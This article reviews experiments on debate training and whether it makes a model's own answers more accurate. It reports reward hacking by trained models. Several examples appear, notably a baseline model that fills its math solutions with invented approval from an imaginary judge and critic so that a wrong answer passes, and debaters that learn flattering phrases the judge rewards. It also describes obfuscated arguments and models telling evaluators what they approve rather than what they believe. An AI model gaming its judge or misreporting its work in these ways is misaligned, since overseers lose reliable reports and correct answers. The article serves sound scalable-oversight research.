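# Does debate training make a language model's own answers more accurate? The experimental evidence

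## What debate training is and what its experiments measure

In debate training, two copies of a language model defend rival answers to a question, or one copy proposes an answer and the other attacks it. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that it wins more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems on work too difficult to check directly, a problem called scalable oversight. For example, a person who cannot verify a long proof can often verify a single step, and the opponent has an incentive to find and point out the step where the proof goes wrong.

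Most people who use a language model ask a question and read one reply, with no opponent to challenge it and no judge to rule on it. Most published experiments on debate training don't directly measure whether it makes that reply more likely to be right.

### The game and its opening answer

In the 2018 version, both agents see a question, and each states an answer of its own choosing, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads everything and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss.

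The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The effect of training on Alice's first move is what matters for the answer a model gives on its own. If she opens with a poor destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so training ought to push her towards an opening that survives every reply.

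This reasoning depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as open to experiment. If the claim holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. One agent presenting evidence to that judge can establish answers in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, while two agents debating optimally can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. This result assumes optimal play, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that training is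 not guaranteed to find it.

The paper's only experiment did not train any debaters. Its judge was an image classifier that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two players who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won on 88.9% of images. Both players chose their pixels with a search procedure that had full access to the judge, so the experiment measured debate's effect on the judge's accuracy and did not test how training affects a debater.

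### Debating in training and debating in use

People can also use debate to help make a decision, with models that haven't been trained to debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues had stronger models argue before weaker ones on reading, mathematics, coding and logic questions, and measured how often the weaker models judged correctly. Much of the debate literature studies debates of this kind, which help someone choose between arguments but leave the debating models unchanged.

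Debate training changes the debaters' weights, so a trained model can answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that when the system is in use "it suffices to stop after step 2", the step at which the agents state their answers. Developers may want to skip the debate because it takes several times as much computation as an answer, and most users want only the answer. The critic's remarks may also be unreliable, because a critic rewarded for defeating the proposer gains by attacking right answers as well as wrong ones. Many reinforcement learning systems similarly train a second network to stabilize learning and drop it afterwards. Google DeepMind kept only the opening response in its 2026 work, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

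At least one plan keeps the critic after training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a developer might one day make for the safety of an AI research agent. In this plan, debates about the agent's answers and actions continue throughout deployment, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. The plan relies on this retraining because a model that learned good behaviour in training may drift from it when conditions change, and a developer who stops using debate after training has no such correction.

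Debate training could improve the answers a model gives alone in two ways. The critic may expose errors the judge would have missed, so that wrong answers receive less reward and the model learns more about the subject, such as mathematics, and less about persuasion. Or the model may learn to check its own reasoning as the critic would. Irving and colleagues thought it plausible that strong models would come to counter their own arguments internally, and remarked that ordinary human thought is often not adversarial enough. But they acknowledged that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. OpenAI added in its announcement that debate supplies a training signal for complex goals but does not by itself make behaviour robust when conditions differ from those of training. Conditions differ in this way when a model trained against an opponent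 answers alone.

### Where the reward comes from

Debate training normally uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves as the model does. Go programs reached superhuman strength this way.

Human verdicts are too slow and expensive for the many thousands of debates that training requires, so in recent experiments a language model usually judges instead. Training in which a model's verdict is the reward is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and debate training with a model as judge is RLAIF with an opponent added. The main alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the output, for example by comparing a final answer with the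 correct one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that RLVR applies only where someone can verify the output objectively. Debate is meant for tasks where no one can. Researchers still test it mostly on questions with known answers so that they can tell whether it worked, and they withhold those answers from the judge.

To measure what the opponent contributes, an experiment needs a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced such a baseline in 2023, called consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed. How the consultant's answer is chosen affects how hard the baseline is to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and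 Goyal object in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this handicaps the consultant by making it defend answers it would not endorse. They prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. Open consultancy is clearly the better comparison for studying the answers a model gives on its own, since a deployed model also picks its own answer.

Any judge makes mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it should track stalls or falls. When the reward comes from a judge's verdict, it is also called judge hacking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models by self-play on grade-school mathematics problems, using a judge that saw a proposed answer but no answer key. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while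 the share that were correct stayed at 0.20. In a debate, a proposer can hack the judge by making wrong answers look right, and a critic can do so by making right answers look wrong.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions under which training with an imperfect automatic checker also raises reward while correctness falls. Studies of debate training often use RLVR as the upper limit on what any judge-based method could achieve, which is reasonable only to the extent that its checker is reliable.

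### Three accuracies

Debate experiments report at least three quantities as accuracy. Judge accuracy is how often the judge reaches the right verdict after reading the debate. Proposer accuracy is how often the model's opening answer is right under the debate instructions. Standalone accuracy is how often the model is right when asked plainly, with no opponent present or mentioned.

An invented example shows how a model's answer in a debate, the judge's verdict and the model's standalone answer can differ in accuracy. The question is how many prime numbers lie between 20 and 40, and the correct answer is four: 23, 29, 31 and 37. Suppose a trained model, acting as the proposer, is warned that a critic will examine its work. It goes through the candidates carefully and answers four. The critic insists that the proposer forgot 39. The judge does not check whether 39 is divisible by three, and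 wrongly rules against the proposer. Asked the same question without the warning, the model counts 39 as a prime and answers five, so its standalone answer is wrong although its answer in the debate was right.

Or suppose the proposer says five in the debate, the critic points out that 39 is 3 × 13, and the judge rejects the answer. The judge is then right even though the proposer is wrong. Counting such cases across a thousand questions gives three separate percentages, and training can raise one while another stays the same or falls.

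Judge accuracy is the measure furthest from what a lone user experiences, but in some experiments it is the only one available. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, so the debaters had no opening answers of their own to score. Even when the proposer chooses its answer, judge accuracy can mislead. A judge who accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the proposer, so judge accuracy rises as the proposer improves, even though the judging is no better.

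Proposer accuracy is much closer to standalone accuracy and easily mistaken for it, but the proposer answers under different instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told the proposer that an opponent would "scrutinize your reasoning and final answer for any possible error or omission", and that the judge might be less capable than the proposer and would depend on its explanation. A model trained with this warning may learn to check its work only when the warning appears. The warning may instead lead the model to write defensively or choose answers that are easy to defend, in which case it may do better without the warning. We can't tell from proposer accuracy alone which of these happens.

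A developer could leave the warning in the instructions after removing the critic. Proposer accuracy would then be a fairly good measure of the deployed system's accuracy, at least on questions like those in the test. But it would not show that the model had become more accurate in general, which is what a user asking an ordinary question needs.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks, so several studies report the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

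performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the baseline scores 70%, the ceiling 80% and the method 74%, the method has recovered 40% of the gap between baseline and ceiling. A method that gains 0.8 points when the gap is two points also recovers 40%, so the percentage means little without the accuracies used to calculate it.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on weak models' labels. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the baseline in that formula is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Kenton and colleagues use the same formula, but their baseline is a strong model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and their ceiling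 is RLVR. Their comparison is stricter because the baseline model has already learned from the judge, so the percentage reflects only what debate adds. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

### Accuracy and honesty

All of these measures compare an answer with the truth, whereas honesty depends on whether the answer matches what the model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. In the example of the primes, a model that takes 39 for a prime and says five is honest but wrong. A model that has worked out the correct count but says five, because it expects the judge to miss the error, is dishonest and wrong. A model could also be dishonest but right, if it believed the count was five and said four to please a judge who knew the correct count.

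Writers on debate do not always distinguish honesty from accuracy. Buhl and colleagues define honesty, for the purposes of their safety argument, as outputting correct answers. This definition is workable when the worry is false research results, but it means that evidence of "honesty" in their sense is evidence of accuracy.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 models factual questions in situations that gave them a reason to lie, then asked about the same facts neutrally to find out what each model believed. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 of the models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Given this evidence, we shouldn't assume that debate training would make a model more honest, even if it made the model more accurate.

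Most debate experiments measure only accuracy, because researchers can check mathematics answers against an answer key but have no such key for a model's beliefs. There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about inferring honesty from accuracy. Friedl and colleagues prove, within a formal model, that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable model will learn to give the answers the evaluator would approve rather than the answers it believes. A critic that catches the evaluator's mistakes would weaken that pressure but could not remove the risk entirely. They also prove that even flawless feedback in training does not guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would err on questions that training never covered.

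## Debaters trained on reading comprehension and scored by the judge

The earliest experiments that trained language models to debate used reading comprehension because researchers can make the judge less informed than the debaters by hiding the text from the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 words. Most questions require understanding the whole story, and on the hard ones, fewer than half of the readers who had 45 seconds to skim the text answered correctly.

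Researchers reduce each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge guessing at random is right half the time. They assign one option to each debater. The judge sees the question, both options and the debaters' arguments, including any passages they quote.

### Anthropic's runs of 2023

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported the first of these experiments. The debaters and the judge all started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's and tried to anticipate objections.

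Debaters had to put every quotation between tags. A program then checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the opposing answer.

In the first runs, Radhakrishnan trained only the debaters, and they soon found phrases that the judge scored highly. A debater defending a wrong answer always began by conceding that the other option might look correct at first glance. This mild judge hacking disappeared once Radhakrishnan also trained the judge in parallel, using the correct answers as labels.

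Over 50 steps of joint training, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never read any arguments, stayed near 67%. The accuracies before and after training pool results from the same set of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. The debaters had learned to win, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between their strength, rated by wins against each other as in chess, and the judge's accuracy. Nobody measured how well the debaters answered questions themselves.

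### A fixed judge and an 8-billion-parameter debater

Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, looked for the relation that Anthropic had not found. They froze the judge while the debaters trained, so any rise in the judge's accuracy had to come from better arguments. The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with its context extended to hold a whole story. Each debate had two turns: both debaters opened without seeing each other's speech, then both replied after reading the two openings. The judge read all four speeches and gave a probability that each side was right.

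The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident, and when given only one side's arguments, it agreed with that side 72% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 1,600 debate and consultancy transcripts, labelled with human judges' verdicts, corrected this. Roughly a tenth of those verdicts are wrong, but the fine-tuned judge's probabilities matched its actual accuracy much better.

Arnesen and colleagues first trained the debaters to imitate 2,574 speeches. Some came from human debaters, but most came from GPT-4 debaters in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which used Best-of-N selection to make its debaters stronger. Arnesen and colleagues mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

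The second stage used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The pairs came from debates in which one debater wrote two speeches at each turn instead of one. Every branch was played out, giving four complete debates and three pairs of speeches. Each speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in its side across the debates that contained it.

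Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. The modified version also uses the size of the difference. It first turns the two rewards into a target probability that speech y₀ is better than speech y₁:

target = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and γ sets how sharply the target responds to a difference in reward. With the paper's value of γ = 7, speeches that earn confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%, while speeches that earn 0.80 and 0.78 give a target of 53%. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs as clear wins for the first speech.

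The model being trained implies a probability of its own:

model = σ(β·[log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

In this formula π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a speech, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the model assigned to it before this stage began. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training then minimises

loss = H(target, model) + α·S(y_w)

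where H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two probabilities agree. S is a small supervised term that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the better speech, y_w. (The paper prints this last term as α times the probability of the better speech, which would push that probability down. Its text makes clear that the aim is to push it up.)

After two rounds of this training, each adding 7,512 pairs, the final debater beat the imitation-trained version in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy on 433 held-out questions was 4 percentage points higher with the final debater than with the imitation-trained one (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' reward was not based on the correct answers.

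### How much the opponent contributed

A judge might do better because it hears both sides, whether or not the debaters respond to each other. To separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the debaters' responses, Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants with the same base model and method as the debaters. They presented the consultants' speeches to the judge in three ways. The accuracies below are averages over all checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save at intervals during training.

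| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only, wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, each replying to the other | 77% |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare two cases side by side. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, as after two-turn debates. Rebuttal, which is supposed to make lying harder than refuting a lie, therefore made no measurable difference in this experiment.

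Training against an opponent still seems to have changed how the debaters argued. A one-turn debate and a one-turn double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference between them must come from training. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. In the two-turn experiment, the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-trained one. The fully trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first.

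The consultants also seem to have learned more tricks specific to their judge. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This is decent evidence that having an opponent discourages judge hacking, at least for a small model and a short training run. A model that has learned to find more of the relevant passages might also answer questions better on its own, but the experiment didn't test this.

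### The problem of assigned sides

Assigning sides leaves the debaters with no answers of their own to score, and it also limits what they can learn. In Arnesen and colleagues' training, both speeches in every DPO pair defend the same answer, so the model learns how to argue for an answer but gets no direct signal about which one to choose. Anthropic's reward did compare the two sides, but each prompt also fixed the side in advance, so a debater on the losing side could improve only by arguing better.

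Any effect on standalone accuracy would be a side effect, and it could be positive or negative. Practice at finding evidence might make the model a better reader. But the model also spends half its training making the best case it can for a false answer, which might make it better at rationalising whatever answer first occurs to it.

Researchers assigned sides so that the judge would always hear a case for the right answer and guessing would score exactly 50%. There is also a safety argument for doing so. If an AI system may be scheming and knows more than its overseers, it seems natural not to let it choose what to argue for. *Open consultancy* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, presents this argument but disagrees with it, arguing that a free choice can work if training makes the system's answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Assigned sides have remained common. *Optimizing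 for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again has debaters defend opposing QuALITY answers, and measures their win rate and the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues later trained proposers that choose their own answers.

To sort the questions by difficulty, Arnesen and colleagues once asked the imitation-trained model which option it would rather defend, and it picked the right one 66% of the time. The judge, which had not read the story, was right in about 77% of debates. Even on the questions where the debater had picked the wrong side, the judge reached the right verdict 65.7% of the time. The judge was a much stronger model, and choosing a side to defend isn't quite the same as answering a question, but these figures still show that judge accuracy can be a poor measure of the debater's own accuracy. The debater had not yet been trained to win, and the paper doesn't report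 how often any later checkpoint picked the right side.

The missing test would have been cheap. It needs no new training, only the saved checkpoints and the held-out questions. Each checkpoint would get the story, the question and the two options in random order, with a plain request for the right answer and no mention of a debate. Four comparisons would then be informative:

- The imitation-trained model against the original Llama, for the effect of copying debate speeches.
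- The final debater against the imitation-trained model, for the effect of training to win.
- The final debater against the final consultant, for the effect of having an opponent in training.
- Each checkpoint's plain answers against its choice of a side to defend, for the effect of the debate instructions.

The 433 questions would be enough to detect a large effect, but detecting a gain of one or two points would need a larger test. At an accuracy of about 66%, the margin of error for a single checkpoint is about 4.5 points either way, and comparing checkpoints on the same questions narrows this only somewhat. A fall in accuracy would also be hard to interpret, since a model trained only to give speeches may have become worse at following ordinary instructions.

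Julian Michael, one of the paper's three authors, described the same gap in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael said that results so far showed the supervisor could become more accurate, but "what we want is that you can train the models to get higher accuracy". Michael expected that to take much more human feedback and computation, and raised a problem that doesn't show up with two-option questions. When both answers in a debate are wrong, it isn't obvious how a judge should choose between them in a way that trains the model towards the truth.

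### A protocol in which the prover answers first

In the theoretical paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a form of debate that is explicitly about the first debater's own answer. They wanted to fix a weakness of debates that break a question into smaller and smaller parts. In those debates, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one.

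Theorists illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these assertions must be false, but finding out which one requires factoring the number.

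The new protocol replaces the critic with an estimator, who doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to express reasonable doubt about where it might be. The proposer, here called the prover, starts by answering a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that this probability favours its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

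1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover gains if these new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

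A human judge checks the remaining claim directly in the last round. The game is zero-sum. For example, if the estimator gave a claim a 90% probability but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, a prover that had said "too high" gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight that grows each round.

If a prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither it nor the estimator can tell which one is false, the estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 0.1, so the prover gains almost nothing from this game.

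However, the estimator can also defeat a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, where small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug is 4-stable, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof of a hundred steps fails if any one step fails, so its ρ is 100. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so fragile arguments quickly become impractical.

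Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for stable arguments whose parts the prover can answer, the prover's opening answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium. Here ε measures how often those two conditions fail and how far the players are from their best strategies. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem that arose from the original preprint's definition of stability. The theorem is about proposer accuracy, which the earlier QuALITY experiments had not tracked during training, but it guarantees nothing about training that doesn't reach equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, so the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

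### A prover that barely moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) followed this recommendation in what they describe as the first full attempt to train language models under the protocol. They used Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with separate copies as prover and estimator, on QuALITY questions. They trained the estimator at every iteration to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth, using labels from stronger commercial models, which also stood in for the human judge. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

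Unlike in the theory, the prover did not choose the opening answer, a difference that matters a great deal for standalone accuracy. Each debate started from a claim that a candidate answer from a base model or the list of options was correct. Even a successful run would therefore have had the same limitation as the earlier experiments with assigned sides.

The run did not succeed. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The KL divergence, which measures how far the trained prover had moved from its starting point, stayed almost perfectly flat. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims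 they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the story.

Guan and Hou make the strong claim that this failure is "structural", not a matter of scale or implementation, because gradient-based training cannot necessarily learn the incentives that a game creates at equilibrium. In support, they compare the theory's assumptions with what happened in their runs. The estimator did not become calibrated, the subclaims drifted away from their parent claims, the prover did not approach a best response, and the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. They add that these problems make each other worse, since incoherent subclaims make the labels noisier, and the estimator learns less from noisy labels.

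They may be right that little about learnability follows from equilibrium results, and the theorem doesn't contradict them. But their experiment can't establish that the obstacle is structural. The 1-billion-parameter prover was updated every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations, so it received about 20 updates. Because the prover stayed where it started, the run doesn't show whether the game's incentives lead to honesty or deception, and it is much better evidence that the prover failed to learn than that debate fails. The flat KL divergence is also hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that agents converged to strategies exploiting the estimator's weaknesses.

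Guan and Hou list several limits of their study and say that the results should not count as a refutation of the protocol. Their hardware restricted them mostly to small models, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. They kept the debates shallow, which excluded the long chains of argument where obfuscation would arise, and they had no measure of obfuscation. The training did not directly reward coherent subclaims. The paper mentions testing final answers on held-out questions but gives no figures, so it provides no evidence about accuracy.

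Their plan for further work has a sensible order. They would first check that the labels are reliable, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and only then train both models together. For that last stage, though, they suggest a slower learning rate for the prover and a stricter penalty for drifting. The prover had hardly moved from its starting point, and both changes would keep it even closer.

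## Reinforcement learning at scale: the Google DeepMind study of 2026

The prover that Guan and Hou trained defended answers it had not chosen, and training hardly changed it. Kenton and colleagues worked with a far larger model, let it choose its own opening answers, and trained it until those answers had clearly improved. They also tracked the accuracy of those answers throughout training. Their study is much better evidence about the answers a model might give alone, although it doesn't measure those answers directly.

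### One model in both roles

The model in training was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. The judge got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge because they think developers may well use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

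The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Half were for training and half for validation. A debate about one problem went as follows:

1. The proposer reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, then wrote a visible solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic read the visible solution, reasoned in a hidden scratchpad of its own, and wrote a critique. Depending on the run, the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess.
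3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was right. It did this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

The RLAIF baseline left out the critique. Of the three conditions, only RLVR used the correct answers in training.

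The training algorithm picked one turn of each debate at random, sampled several versions of it, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. It then updated the model only on the turn that varied, making it more likely to produce the solutions that held up best under critique or the critiques that most hurt the verdict on a solution. In a two-turn debate, about half of each training batch therefore taught the model to solve problems and half taught it to critique solutions.

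### A two-point gain in accuracy

Kenton and colleagues compared the best validation accuracy that the proposer reached under each kind of training.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

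Most of the improvement came from training without a critic. The model began a little below 66.7%, so training against the judge alone added about six points, and debate added two more.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high. Their calculation treats every sampled answer as independent, but answers to the same hard question tend to be wrong together. If this correlation cut the effective sample to a quarter of its nominal size, the same two-point difference would give a probability of about 93%.

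Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with different settings, three with different word limits and one with different instructions for the critic. They write that the debate runs reached similar peaks and varied about as much as the baseline runs did, which makes pooling reasonable, but they don't list the peak of each run. With only seven runs, even a result in which every debate run beat every baseline run would happen by chance one time in 35.

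The way the researchers chose each run's peak probably also favors debate slightly. They used the correct answers to find the stretch of training with the best validation accuracy, then reported the accuracy in that same stretch. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. The debate runs stayed level near their best accuracy, so they had more chances to score high by chance than runs that peaked briefly and declined.

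The ceiling estimate comes from a single RLVR run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. If it were the same distance above the estimate, debate would have recovered about 34%. A gain of roughly two points is plausible on this evidence, but the figure of 45% for the share of the gap recovered is much less certain than it looks.

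### How the judge held up

In the baseline, accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues argue that this persistence matters more in practice than peak accuracy, because a developer who has no answer key can't see where accuracy peaks and so can't stop there. This is a good argument, since debate is meant for cases where there is no answer key.

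To see whether the judge was the cause of the decline, they measured its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth.

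Suppose that 74 of 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 66 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so 84 of its verdicts are correct and its MCC is 0.58. Later, when the proposer has learned what the judge tends to accept, the judge accepts 73 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Its correct verdicts fall only from 84 to 77, but its MCC falls by about half, to 0.28. The proposer's average reward rises from about 0.74 to 0.95, although its answers are no better.

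Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC over training. MCC declined steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate. The measure is imperfect, partly because the judge had instructions to reject solutions that relied on advanced outside results without proof, while the accuracy check covered only the final answer. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore sometimes appear to be wrong. MCC could also fall because the proposer's remaining mistakes had become subtler.

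The transcripts show that the baseline model was almost certainly hacking the judge. It learned to insert made-up remarks into its solutions and attribute them to the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One late baseline solution shows how this worked. A boss drops nine numbered letters onto a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the letters that remain after lunch? The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first after lunch, which gives 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The real judge accepted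 the solution, much of which consists of an imaginary critic approving each step and an imaginary judge calling the logic clean.

These tricks did not appear in the late debate transcripts, although the proposer still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Inventing a critic's approval is presumably less effective when a real critic replies next. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the steadier judge kept the proposer learning mathematics for longer and so raised its peak performance, but they don't know the exact mechanism.

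### Slower learning as a rival explanation

The debate runs added a critic, but they also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Kenton and colleagues lowered it to keep the two-player game stable. They cite the lower rate and the divided training batch to explain why debate took longer to reach its peak. Slower learning could also be part of the reason hacking took longer to appear.

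The difference could be large. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. If the two effects simply multiplied, the solutions would change about an eighth as fast per step, and a whole debate run would correspond to the first eighth of a baseline run. Real training algorithms don't scale this exactly, but the baseline might also have looked much better if Kenton and colleagues had stopped it an eighth of the way through.

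Other experiments confirm that the learning rate can matter this much. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking under RLVR, training suppressed one kind of hack in all ten runs at each of the three smallest learning rates and amplified it in all ten at the two largest. *SimHack* (2026), which presents a method for predicting when hacking will begin, also found that the learning rate affects when it begins.

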